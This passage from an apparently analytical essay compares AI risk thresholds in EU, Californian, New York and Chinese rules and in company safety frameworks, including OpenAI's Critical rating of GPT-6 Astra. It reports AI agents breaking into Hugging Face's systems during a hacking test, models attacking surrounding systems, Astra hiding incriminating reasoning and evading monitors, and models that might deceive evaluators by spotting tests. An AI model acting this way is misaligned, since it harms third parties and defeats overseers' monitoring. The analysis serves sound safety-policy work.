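The code fixes the procedure and leaves the level of acceptable risk to each provider. The main defence of this arrangement, from the Georgetown University think tank CSET (2025), is that a provider that has defined its criteria in advance can't loosen them when a release is at stake. Henry Papadatos, who commented on drafts of the code, added in AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* (2025) that regulators would struggle to set thresholds for every risk because AI risk management is so new. He wants regulators to set these thresholds eventually, and cites the FAA's one-in-a-billion limit as the model.

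CSET also warned that companies had almost universally left their acceptable risk levels undefined, and that commercial interests could easily get in the way of caution. Outsiders may not notice these problems, because providers have to publish only summaries, and only where that is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. For one company, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) found no evidence that it had asked the public or regulators what risk they would accept.

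The promise to fix criteria in advance is also weaker than CSET suggests. Commitment 4 allows a provider to update its framework and doesn't stop it from moving a tier from 20 tasks to 25 after a disappointing test. The provider would have to record how and why it made the change, justify the new tier, and give the new version to the AI Office (the part of the Commission that supervises these models) within five business days. These requirements are a real deterrent only if someone at the AI Office reads the change and objects.

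Vague methods are harder to object to. *Global AI Governance Overview* (2025) criticises the code for requiring measurable tiers without giving enough guidance on how to make them work. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, point out that the code requires "state of the art" risk modelling but doesn't define it, and that experts disagree about what it is.

The AI Office has been able to enforce the law only since 2 August 2026. The Commission can now evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, 2026). The office sent its first requests for information on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). But the evaluation unit has 36 staff (Stan,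 *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, 2026), while the code's drafters had recommended 100 for the AI safety unit. The FAA's experience with the 737 MAX suggests that staffing matters more than the wording of any threshold.

Signing the code doesn't settle whether a provider has obeyed the law, either. Providers can rely on the code to demonstrate compliance, but only formal European standards confer a "presumption of conformity", according to *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026). CSET and AI Frontiers both wrote, mistakenly, that signatories gain this presumption. The European Commission lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories, and xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta refused to sign, but it still has to comply with the Act by some other route.

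Letting providers choose their own acceptable levels of risk was reasonable in 2025, when a regulator would have had to guess, but it becomes harder to defend as evidence comes in. The AI Office receives the signatories' frameworks and reports almost entirely unredacted, so it can compare the levels that different companies accept and ask the most lenient ones to explain their choices. HSE began similarly, by finding out what risks British industries already ran.

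The drafters themselves set one graded scale, for reporting incidents. A provider has two days to report that its model contributed to a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for serious harm to health, property or the environment, or for a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights. Providers have longer to report a death than a disruption of infrastructure, so the order probably reflects how quickly the authorities need to act as well as how bad the harm is.

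### California and New York

California's law, SB 53, has applied since January 2026 and covers about five to eight companies, according to Brookings. Its formal title is the California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025). It defines a "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's model will materially contribute to either of two outcomes:

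- the death of, or serious injury to, more than 50 people
- more than $1 billion in damage to property or loss of property

According to a California State Assembly analysis, the harm must also come from a single incident in which the model takes one of a few listed actions. The model might give expert-level help with a biological weapon, carry out a cyberattack or a crime such as theft without meaningful human oversight, or evade its developer's control. Brookings and others describe the first figure as 50 deaths, but serious injuries also count, so an incident with far fewer deaths could qualify.

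These numbers define which harms count. Aviation's table sets a maximum probability for each level of severity, but California's law defines one level and sets no maximum probability for it. A 1-in-10 chance of killing 60 people and a 1-in-10,000 chance could both be catastrophic risks, provided that each is "material", which the law does not define numerically.

The voice assistant's harm would fall well outside the law, even though it is large and likely. The added losses of $100 million are a tenth of the law's threshold, they come from thousands of separate calls, and human criminals direct the fraud.

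California's law requires developers to publish a framework that explains, among other things, the thresholds they use to tell whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk. The law expressly allows these thresholds to have several tiers. It does not ban the release of a model that crosses one, but a developer must follow its own framework or face penalties of up to $1 million per violation. California therefore enforces a limit that the company wrote. This gives companies a reason to promise little, although publication lets customers and critics see what they have promised.

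Legislators halved the casualty figure in SB 53 while working on the bill. An earlier version required more than 100 people to be killed or seriously injured, according to another analysis by the California State Assembly. The change brought smaller disasters within the law but did not alter how likely a disaster is allowed to be.

New York's RAISE Act also started with a higher threshold. The version that Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025 defined "critical harm" as at least 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage (Davis Wright Tremaine, *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate*, 2025). The final version, which she signed on 27 March 2026, brings key definitions into line with California's (Wiley, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). Like SB 53, it requires developers to explain their approach to "catastrophic risk" thresholds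 (Davis Polk), so New York appears to have adopted California's figure of 50 along with the term.

The RAISE Act and its figures do not take effect until 1 January 2027. The Act gives New York's Department of Financial Services broad authority to make rules, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The department could use that authority to make the duties more specific than California's.

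### China's grades and the international red lines

China has a graded scheme, but it is guidance rather than law. The second version of its AI Safety Governance Framework, which a national standards committee published in September 2025, grades an AI system's risk by where and how widely people use it and how capable it is. These factors are easier to observe than a probability of harm. The framework combines the EU's two methods, sorting by use and sorting by capability.

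Scientists and campaigners have asked governments for much simpler rules. In March 2024 the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings between leading Chinese and Western scientists, produced a statement in Beijing with five red lines. It said that no AI system should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help, seek undue power, substantially help anyone design weapons of mass destruction, autonomously carry out cyberattacks that cause serious losses, or consistently mislead its designers and regulators about its ability to do any of these things.

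The lines on weapons and cyberattacks require judgments of degree. Two laboratories could easily disagree about how much help is "substantial" or which losses are "serious". Jackson and colleagues likewise argue that the phrase "meaningful uplift", used in company thresholds for biological weapons, identifies the right danger but is too vague to enforce consistently. The line on self-copying is much clearer, because a tester can see whether a model has copied itself.

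The Global Call for AI Red Lines, launched during the UN General Assembly in September 2025, urged governments to agree on red lines, and ways to enforce them, by the end of 2026. It left the list open but suggested candidates such as mass surveillance, self-replication and AI control of nuclear weapons.

Supporters of bans can point to the treaties against chemical weapons, biological weapons and landmines, which Jackson and colleagues describe as precedents for treating some risks as categorically intolerable. The comparison works best for bans on particular uses of AI. A government can promise not to let AI launch nuclear weapons, much as it can promise not to lay mines. A ban on a capability is harder to obey, because a developer may not learn what a model can do until it has trained and tested it. Such a ban would need rules about when to pause training for tests, and probably a warning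 level set below the prohibited level.

Governments have made less progress than the campaigners wanted. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, 27 countries and the EU agreed to work on shared thresholds for severe risks and planned to have proposals ready for the next summit, in Paris. The Paris declaration of February 2025 contained no thresholds. By early December 2026, weeks before the Global Call's deadline, governments had not agreed on red lines. The closest equivalent in force across several countries is the EU's list of prohibited practices, which covers uses such as social scoring but not the self-replication or weapons design that worried the scientists in Beijing.

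## What have AI companies done at their own thresholds?

EU and Californian law leave AI companies to decide how much risk is acceptable. The companies set out their decisions in safety frameworks, which are published policies that set thresholds and describe what the company will do when a model reaches one. Models at Anthropic and OpenAI have reached several of these thresholds. In the best-documented cases, the company added safeguards and released the model, once after pausing some of its training for weeks.

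### Five frameworks

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two levels, "High" and "Critical", for each of the three kinds of capability it tracks: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), now in version 3.4, has four thresholds that do not form a single scale. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (September 2025 version) sets separate "critical capability levels" for each kind of danger.

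Two other developers state their limits differently. The August 2025 framework from Elon Musk's company xAI sets maximum rates of bad behaviour in tests. The July 2025 framework from Shanghai AI Laboratory and the consultancy Concordia AI uses coloured zones.

| Developer | Levels | What triggers them | What the developer must do |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Two in each of three areas | In biology, High means real help for a novice making a known weapon. Critical means enabling an expert to develop a highly dangerous new one. | At High, add safeguards before release. At Critical, halt development until OpenAI has specified good enough safeguards. |
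| Anthropic | Four separate thresholds | Help with known chemical or biological weapons, help with new ones, the opportunity to sabotage important work, and automated research | Keep up planned safeguards, and report every three to six months on the remaining risk and whether the benefits justify it. |
| Google DeepMind | One or two for each danger | Abilities in areas such as weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation and AI research | Before general release, make a written case that the risk is acceptable. |
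| xAI | One limit for each test | Answering 1 in 20 or more forbidden requests, or lying in half or more of the cases in an honesty test | Keep the rate below the limit. |
| Shanghai AI Laboratory | Three zones | Crossing a "yellow line" (early warning) or a "red line" (intolerable) | Green allows routine release, yellow requires stronger safeguards and controlled release, and red means suspending development, release or both. |

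Shanghai's red line is what Ziosi and colleagues call a tripwire, because it stops a release, while OpenAI's High level is one step in a graded series of safeguard levels. OpenAI's Critical level is harder to classify because it requires a halt, as a tripwire would, but only until OpenAI has specified the safeguards that level needs. OpenAI can therefore turn it into another safeguard level by writing its own standard.

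None of the five companies sets a maximum acceptable probability of serious harm. OpenAI comes closest on severity, calling a harm "severe" if thousands of people die or are gravely injured, or if the economic damage runs to hundreds of billions of dollars. The voice assistant's $100 million in added fraud is less than a thousandth of that amount. But OpenAI requires only that safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. xAI sets a 1-in-20 limit on the probability that its model answers a forbidden request, but nobody knows how many such answers lead to an attack.

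xAI's framework also shows how easily a company can change a limit that it wrote itself. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, report that a draft contained specific capability thresholds, which xAI removed from the final version. Its model Grok 4, already on the market, exceeded the draft's thresholds for cyberattacks.

### OpenAI goes from four levels to two

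OpenAI's first framework, from December 2023, rated models Low, Medium, High or Critical. OpenAI could release a model only if its rating after safeguards was Medium or below, and could develop it further only if that rating was High or below.

In April 2025 OpenAI dropped its Low and Medium ratings because they "were not operationally involved" in its work. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) presented the revision as a sharper focus on the risks that matter most. The reason for dropping the ratings is fair, because neither one stopped a release and almost any useful model would have reached Medium. It is similar to the case for the FDA's cut from three levels to two. But a rise from Low to Medium publicly signaled that a model was getting closer to High, and OpenAI now has no level that gives this warning.

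The revision also dropped the requirement that safeguards bring a dangerous model down to Medium risk, a level with a written description. Safeguards now have to "sufficiently minimize" the risk, and critics pointed out that this phrase could describe the right safeguards for a model of any capability. An internal Safety Advisory Group judges whether the safeguards are sufficient, OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision, and a committee of the board oversees it.

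OpenAI may also relax its safeguards in an area if a rival releases a High or Critical model without comparable protection. It must first confirm this rigorously. It must also judge that relaxing them would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce the change, and stay more protective than the rival. These conditions slow the shared weakening of standards that Stelling and colleagues warn of, but don't rule it out, because a company's safeguards can be slightly stronger than a careless rival's and still be inadequate.

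OpenAI also narrowed the scope of its framework. It stopped tracking persuasion, which it said did not fit its definition of severe harm, and moved nuclear and radiological weapons to a list of research topics. But the EU's code requires companies to assess manipulation, and in May 2026 OpenAI published a separate Frontier Governance Framework for European and Californian law that covers manipulation and loss of control (OpenAI, 2026). Anthropic also keeps a separate compliance document. Regulators may therefore enforce different policies from the ones the public debates.

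### Anthropic gives up its pause commitment

Anthropic's first policy, from September 2023, used "AI Safety Levels" (ASLs), each a set of safeguards for models of a given capability. It defined ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail but left ASL-4 and above mostly blank, because Anthropic hoped to define them once it understood more capable models better. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still described the policy as a commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep risks "below acceptable levels". GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that Anthropic had to pause if it could not put the required safeguards in place before reaching the next level.

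Anthropic loosened several details before it gave up the pause:

- In October 2024 it decided that a model's ability to copy itself and survive on its own would no longer trigger ASL-3 automatically, only further tests. It also dropped a fixed sixfold safety margin, because it could not predict how large the margin should be.
- In March 2025 it gave up a promise to define the tests for each level before its models reached the level below. The EU's code now requires something similar, since a provider must always have a tier above its current model.
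- In May 2025 it excluded sophisticated insiders from the thieves that ASL-3 security has to stop. It argued that the main danger at this level came from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, which theft by a few employees would hardly affect.

It tightened some things as well, adding thresholds for AI research in 2024 and for help to state weapons programmes in 2025.

Anthropic made the big change to its policy in version 3.0, on 24 February 2026, and gave several reasons (Anthropic, 2026). It had expected thresholds to be clear moments when it could persuade other companies and governments to act, but its models approached them without clearly crossing them. Governments had also moved slowly, and one company alone might be unable to build the safeguards for higher levels. The think tank RAND had judged that security against the most capable states was "currently not possible"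 and would probably need help from national security agencies. Anthropic could have defined ASL-4 and ASL-5 so that they were easy to meet, but said this would undermine the policy's intent.

Anthropic's main argument is that if a careful company pauses while others continue, the least careful ones set the pace and the careful company loses its influence. Semafor described the old policy as a "binary trigger" and quoted an executive who saw no sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

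The current policy separates what Anthropic plans to do by itself from what it recommends for the whole industry. It promises to delay in two situations:

- Anthropic has, or will soon have, a "highly capable" model, and clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon. It will then delay as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead.
- Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to having one, can make that argument. It will then delay until its own safeguards are at least as good.

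Neither promise covers the situation that worried Anthropic, where several companies are close together and one is careless. "Highly capable" refers only to the threshold for automated AI research, so a model that could help design a new biological weapon would not by itself trigger either promise.

Anthropic has also changed its acceptance criterion. It used to promise an acceptable level of risk, and now promises to explain why it believes a model's benefits justify its risks. This resembles the test for medical devices, except that most of the people at risk from a pandemic are not Anthropic's customers. The chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer decide. If they rely heavily on the argument that other companies' models are just as dangerous, the board and an independent trust must also approve.

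The AI blogger thezvi wrote in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders think Anthropic broke its word, and some concluded that voluntary safety commitments are worthless. GovAI notes in Anthropic's favour that the company did not lower any existing safeguard. The critics are right that a promise to pause is useful mainly when pausing would hurt the company, and Anthropic withdrew its promise before it had to pause. The argument about competition has some merit, but every leading company can make it, and if they all do, none will pause first.

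### The threshold for automated research

The timing of the rewrite made the critics more suspicious about one threshold. Two weeks earlier, on 10 February 2026, Anthropic (2026) announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold for automating entry-level AI research. It added that ruling this out was getting harder and depended on more subjective judgements than it would like. Version 3.0 has no threshold at that level. Its research threshold covers AI that could do, or dramatically accelerate, the work of large teams of top researchers.

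Anthropic has had trouble defining this higher threshold too. A model now crosses it if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI has plausibly doubled the rate of progress, so that two years' progress happens in one. If computing power and efficiency each normally improve threefold in a year, the combined yearly gain is ninefold, and a doubled rate would make it 81-fold (9 × 9).

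In July 2026 Anthropic clarified that a model crosses this part of the threshold only if AI speeds up progress overall. If progress would have slowed to threefold a year without AI, and AI keeps it at ninefold, the model has not crossed it, even though AI accounts for a large part of the progress. Anthropic chose this condition because it wants to detect runaway self-improvement, and a steady trend might simply continue. The aim is defensible, but the condition lets AI take over much of the research before the threshold has any effect.

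Anthropic published a report on the sabotage risk from Opus 4.6 without waiting for the old threshold to be crossed. Crossing it would have required the company to explain the risk that a model might pursue goals of its own.

### Two precautionary ratings in 2025

Anthropic first used ASL-3 in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. It could no longer rule out that the model could significantly help someone with basic training make a chemical or biological weapon, though it had not established this. It therefore released the model with the ASL-3 safeguards, including classifiers (smaller AI models that check requests and answers for dangerous content) and tighter security against theft.

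OpenAI made much the same decision two months later. It treated ChatGPT Agent, which can use a computer to carry out tasks, as its first High model in biology. It had no definitive proof that the system could help a novice cause severe harm, but applied the High safeguards as a precaution and released it. The company had been preparing since June, according to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026).

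In both cases the company followed its rules without waiting for proof that its model had crossed the threshold. Graded tiers make this kind of caution easier. If Anthropic was wrong about Opus 4, the result was some unnecessary filtering and security, which it later called reasonable. If crossing the threshold had meant cancelling the product, the company would have had a strong motive to wait for firmer evidence, which might never have come. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial of whether its models help people with biological work, but the results were ambiguous, and such studies take so long that newer models are out by the time they finish.

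### GPT-6 Astra reaches "Critical"

OpenAI's Critical level was a harder test, because the framework calls for a halt at that level. A model reaches it in cybersecurity if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws ("zero-days") of every severity in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when given only a general goal.

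On 7 August 2026 OpenAI announced that it could not rule out this level for Astra, a model still in development. It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, disclosed that the company had also stopped reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned training run was still on hold.

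Astra was one of two reasons for the pause. The other was an accident, not involving Astra, in which OpenAI's AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while taking a hacking test.

OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August. It formally rated Astra as Critical on 1 September, its first model at that level, and released it on 3 September. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) gives the evidence for the rating. Astra scored 100% on a public test of turning known flaws into working attacks. OpenAI suspected that Astra might have seen some of the answers in training, so it built a new test from 20 recently disclosed flaws. During that test, Astra found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In an expert-led assessment, Astra also took over a computer through a well-protected browser when the browser opened a single file.

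OpenAI followed its own rule only loosely. Its framework requires it to "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards for the Critical level, but the company continued smaller-scale training under stricter controls. It could reply that the duty applies only to models that have reached Critical, and that its new requirements were in place by the time it gave Astra that rating. This reading is reasonable, but it lets a company avoid a halt by delaying the rating until its requirements are ready. OpenAI had also expected to update the framework before any model became Critical, but on 18 August, when Astra was already suspected of having reached that level, the company still described the update as future work.

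OpenAI's new safeguards for Astra were substantial. In tests with tricks meant to bypass its restrictions, Astra refused 91.5% of harmful hacking requests, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. In a simulation based on the Hugging Face accident, Sol tried to attack the surrounding systems in 56% of tests and Astra in none. OpenAI also monitors Astra's reasoning and actions whenever it uses tools, and can stop it automatically. In August, OpenAI estimated that its internal monitoring needed about 20% as much computing power as the work being monitored. The company initially gave only a small group of testers access to the most advanced hacking abilities.

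However, OpenAI's announcements give no pass mark for these results. If an attacker had ten independent tricks, each with an 8.5% chance of success, there would be about a 59% chance that at least one would work (1 − 0.915¹⁰). Real attempts are not independent, and OpenAI has other defences besides the model's refusals, so the true figure could be far lower. But outsiders can't tell whether 91.5% was comfortably enough, barely enough or just what OpenAI had achieved by September.

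Monitoring the model's written reasoning had also become a weaker safeguard. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra controls its written reasoning better than Sol does and is less likely to reveal incriminating information there. When testers told Astra to evade the monitors, it sometimes succeeded.

OpenAI therefore allowed the release, with restrictions, 27 days after it first suspected that the model was Critical. In practice, the level that looked most like a single limit worked as one of several graded tiers.

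### The UK's test of the Astra models

GPT-6.2 Astra followed in November, also rated Critical. On 1 December the AI Security Institute, a UK government research body, published *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), which describes tests of both models on a simulated company network called Zero Energy. According to the report, the network's designers had reviewed its security and had not deliberately left a way in.

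GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 attempts, according to Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026). Its fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost an estimated $50 in computing, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). GPT-6 Astra also succeeded in every run it completed, while Sol never succeeded. The institute said the results support OpenAI's Critical rating for both models.

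The institute had turned off the models' safeguards against hacking, no security team was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models a head start. The missing defenders and the error make the result somewhat weaker evidence of what the models could do to a real company. Turning off the safeguards was the right way to test a capability threshold, but it means the result supports only OpenAI's first judgement, that the models are dangerous without safeguards. The test did not assess the second judgement, that the safeguards are good enough, which the release depended on.

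### Anthropic slows down without a trigger

Anthropic's longest announced delay came nine months after it gave up its commitment to pause. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in November 2026 that the company had postponed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment (making the model behave as intended). According to the passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), no incident prompted the delay. Amodei also announced that Anthropic would hold back general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved.

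Anthropic's policy did not require the delay, though since April it had included an explicit statement that the company could pause whenever it saw fit. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) still considers stopping AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", but wants laws that make companies slow down enough to build AI safely.

Lifland (2026) wrote in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* that the essay was a step in the right direction but did not go far enough. Lifland and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, want companies to pause AI research as soon as possible while the United States negotiates a slowdown with China. They estimated that Anthropic's delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days.

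The delay is evidence that companies will sometimes slow down without a binding rule. But outsiders can't rely much on a voluntary delay. Anthropic's policy gave no way to predict this one, and nobody can hold the company to it if a competitor pulls ahead in January.

### SaferAI's scores for risk tolerance

The most detailed comparison of company frameworks is a study by Stelling and colleagues for SaferAI, an AI risk management non-profit. They scored 12 frameworks on 65 criteria derived from practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A framework scores 0% on a criterion if it does not mention the subject and 100% if it meets the highest possible standard.

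| Framework | Overall score | Score for analysing and evaluating risk |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (May 2025 version) | 34% | 21% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 28% |
| Meta | 21% | 27% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 21% |
| xAI | 16% | 21% |
| Cohere (lowest overall) | 8% | 5% |
| Median of all 12 | 18% | 17% |
| Best score on every criterion combined | 51% | 28% |

The second column includes risk tolerance, the most risk a company is willing to accept. Every company scored below 25% on defining it. A company could get credit from SaferAI for describing an unacceptable scenario, or for naming a number of deaths or an amount of economic damage, and did not need to give a precise probability for every criterion. Most thresholds instead used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" with no measurable condition.

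The bottom row shows that a company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would score 75% for governance, such as oversight by the board, but only 28% for analysing and evaluating risk. Companies can copy good governance from their competitors, but none has a well-defined risk tolerance for the others to copy.

The scores have limits. SaferAI graded what companies promised in their frameworks, so a company that broke detailed promises would outscore a careful one with a vague framework. xAI released Grok 4 without a model card (a summary of a model's tests and limits), although it had committed to sharing its evaluation results. SaferAI also helped write the framework of the Emirati company G42, which came third with 24%. Anthropic came first with a version of its framework that still contained the pause commitment.

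Even so, the low scores for risk tolerance fit what happened with Astra. OpenAI had promised only to "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, so critics could dispute whether Astra's safeguards were good but had no stated limit to compare them with. If OpenAI had set a limit, such as a 1-in-10,000 yearly chance of severe harm from any one model, it would have had to argue that the safeguards kept the risk below that figure, and critics could have challenged its estimate.

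## What speaks for a single line between tolerable and intolerable?

Outsiders can check whether a company has stayed within a stated limit. OpenAI had no such limit when it released Astra. Supporters of a single line also argue that companies can't easily bargain it away, and that whoever draws it has to say openly how much risk society should bear. They add that if a harm is irreversible, it doesn't matter how far beyond the line it falls.

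### Deciding before the results are in

Suppose a company estimates a 3-in-10,000 yearly chance that terrorists will use its new model to carry out a biological attack. Without a limit, its executives, who have spent heavily on the model and want to release it, can decide that the chance is small. If the company has already published a limit of 1 in 10,000, they must make the model safer, change the limit in public or find a reason to lower the estimate. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* makes this case for fixing limits in advance, and adds that a limit makes a risk estimate harder to ignore.

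The same paper concedes that a limit gives analysts a reason to estimate low. A biological attack has several steps, such as having the idea, acquiring the pathogen, growing it, preparing it for use and releasing it. If analysts cut the probability of each of these five steps by a fifth, an estimate of 3 in 10,000 falls to 0.98 in 10,000 (3 × 0.8⁵), and the model passes. No single change would look suspicious, because nobody knows these probabilities to within a fifth. The paper suggests giving each step to a different assessor and bringing in outsiders. An assessor who sees only one step can't easily tell what figure would let the model pass.

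Precommitment also fails if the company can quietly move the limit, and several companies have rewritten theirs. The argument from precommitment is therefore stronger when a regulator sets the limit. It also supports tiers fixed in advance, but a breach of a single line is easier to recognise because the company can't describe it as a move from one level to the next.

### A limit that outsiders can check

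Baruch Fischhoff, an American decision scientist, criticizes single limits but wrote in *Acceptable Risk* (1994) that a fixed level gives designers a clear target. Regulators settle the ethical and political questions once, when they write the standard, and their staff can then check compliance mechanically. The public can judge how well the rule protects them without studying the engineering.

AI companies' thresholds don't yet offer this. Anterola, Ball and colleagues point out in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) that companies often rely on private tests and define their thresholds differently. Google DeepMind's threshold for cyberattacks depends on how much extra harm a model would cause, while OpenAI's High level depends on what the model can do, so one model could cross OpenAI's threshold but not Google DeepMind's. Anthropic put off setting a cyber threshold, then dropped the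 category from its policy in February 2026 without setting one.

The proposed remedy is a common minimum threshold and a shared way to measure risk against it, though companies could still set stricter limits. For misuse, Anterola and colleagues would calculate expected annual harm by multiplying the number of attempts per year by the chance that each succeeds and the harm from each success. An auditor can challenge each of these numbers separately. Suppose criminals make 1,000 attempts a year on a certain kind of target, 2% succeed, and each success costs $1 million. The expected harm is $20 million a year. If a model raises the attempts to 1,500 and the success rate to 3%, expected harm rises by $25 million, to $45 million.

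However, most of the values in their own cyber calculation are illustrative guesses, and they found the evidence on biological weapons too thin to support any numerical floor. This limits how well outsiders can check a line, because they would need to check the measurement behind it.

### Saying how much risk is acceptable

A company that releases a powerful model accepts some risk on everyone's behalf, whether or not it says how much. Newman, Raman and colleagues (2025), in *How to Say No to the Next AI Release*, argue that "private companies must not be the only ones deciding what is 'safe enough'". They want governments, academics and civil society to help set the thresholds as well as check them.

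Publishing a numerical limit lets people dispute it, though it doesn't make them agree. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* cites a survey of industries and countries in which the acceptable yearly likelihood of an accident killing 1,000 people ranged from 1 in a million to 1 in 100 billion, a 100,000-fold difference. People can argue about that difference only because regulators published their limits.

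### Harms that nobody can undo

Society usually learns from accidents and tightens its rules afterwards. It can't do this after an extinction, and after a severe pandemic millions of people would already have died. For such harms, a decision-maker needs to know whether the risk is too high. Ranking the models that exceed the limit has little use, because nobody will release any of them.

This is the argument most specific to a single line, and it works for release decisions. It works less well for deciding what to do with the model afterward. A developer that has trained a model past the line still has it on its servers, where someone could steal it. A model slightly past the line may need tighter security, while one far past it may need government protection or deletion.

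Irreversibility also makes differences in risk below the line more important. A yearly chance of 1 in 10,000 adds up to about 1% over a century, while a yearly chance of 1 in a million adds up to about 0.01%. A yearly limit of 1 in 10,000 permits both, but a society that can't recover from the harm has good reason to prefer the lower risk.

### Where Raman and colleagues would draw the line

The fullest case for such limits comes from Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025) at the University of California, Berkeley. In *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, they call intolerable risks "absolute" and see no benefit that could justify giving up reasonable efforts to avoid them. Because evidence is scarce and the harm could be enormous, they advise developers and governments to aim for "good, not perfect" thresholds now and to err on the side of safety.

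One proposal builds in a safety margin by placing the limit at a "substantial" increase in risk, before the increase becomes "severe". Some thresholds should be strict red lines that apply regardless of a model's safeguards, because users can often get around safeguards with clever prompts or remove them with further training. The proposal also measures added risk mainly against older tools such as internet searches, so that the baseline doesn't rise with each new model.

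Developers must also decide how to apply the limit when an estimate is uncertain. Suppose a study finds that a model raises attackers' chance of success by 18 percentage points, with a plausible range of 8 to 28, and the limit is 25. The average is within the limit, but the upper end of the range exceeds it. Raman and colleagues would call for a larger study.

The 25-point limit comes from their case study on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In the experiments they recommend, some participants plan a mock attack using only the internet, others also use the model, and experts grade the plans. The model poses an intolerable risk if, for any stage of an attack, it adds at least 25 percentage points to the chance of success or to the plan's accuracy or completeness. For results on other scales, the limit is half the distance from novice to expert, provided this is at least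 10 points. If novices score 30 and experts 80, the risk is intolerable when the model raises novices' scores to 55.

Raman and colleagues describe their thresholds as conservative, but a 25-point limit leaves room for a large increase in danger. Suppose an attacker has a 50% chance of completing each of the five steps described earlier, which gives about a 3% chance of completing them all (0.5⁵). A model that adds 24 points to every step raises the overall chance to about 22% (0.74⁵). The attack is about seven times as likely to succeed, yet the gain at each step and the overall gain of 19 points are both below the limit.

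Another case study concerns models that deceive the people testing them. Raman and colleagues are highly confident that no developer should let a model become able to deceive its evaluators "substantially and persistently" about its abilities or safety. They don't think anyone can yet detect such deception reliably, so they suggest testing whether a model can tell a test from real use, an ability that makes the deception possible. If the model is right at least 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, they say the developer should stop scaling it up unless there is strong evidence that it is aligned.

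A small test would often give the wrong answer. With 100 questions, a model that only guesses has about a 3% chance of scoring 60 or more, while a model with a true rate of exactly 60% would score below 60 nearly half the time. Developers can fix this by asking more questions. But a deceptive model might deliberately answer at random, as Raman and colleagues themselves note, and developers can't fix that. The 60% figure is therefore only preliminary.

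Even these supporters of firm limits want developers to act before reaching them. They call for wider testing and more safety work after a small increase in dangerous ability, and crossing some of their thresholds would lead to stronger risk management instead of a halt.

### Weapons bans as a precedent

The weapons treaties that Jackson and colleagues cite as precedents show that governments can ban a whole class of weapon without first agreeing on how much harm each weapon would do, and they also show what a ban needs to work.

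The chemical weapons treaty's ban is a single line, but inspectors enforce it with the help of tiers. Because some chemicals have peaceful uses, such as chlorine, which purifies water, the treaty defines a chemical weapon largely by its purpose. It also sorts the chemicals of most concern into three lists with different controls, and lets a country keep up to one tonne of those on the strictest list for purposes such as medical research.

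The biological weapons treaty has no inspectorate, and the Soviet Union ran a vast secret biological weapons programme after joining it. Countries can also withdraw from a ban, as Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland decided to do with the landmine treaty in 2025 because they feared a Russian attack.

A model that is good at biology is more like chlorine than a landmine, because most people would use it for legitimate work. The rules on "dual-use research of concern", which cover legitimate biological research that others could misuse, are therefore a closer precedent. Jackson and colleagues call them the most technically mature attempt to use thresholds to govern capabilities that could enable mass harm. But these rules make a weaker case for outright prohibition, because they exist to manage research that society wants to continue.

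### Just above and just below the line

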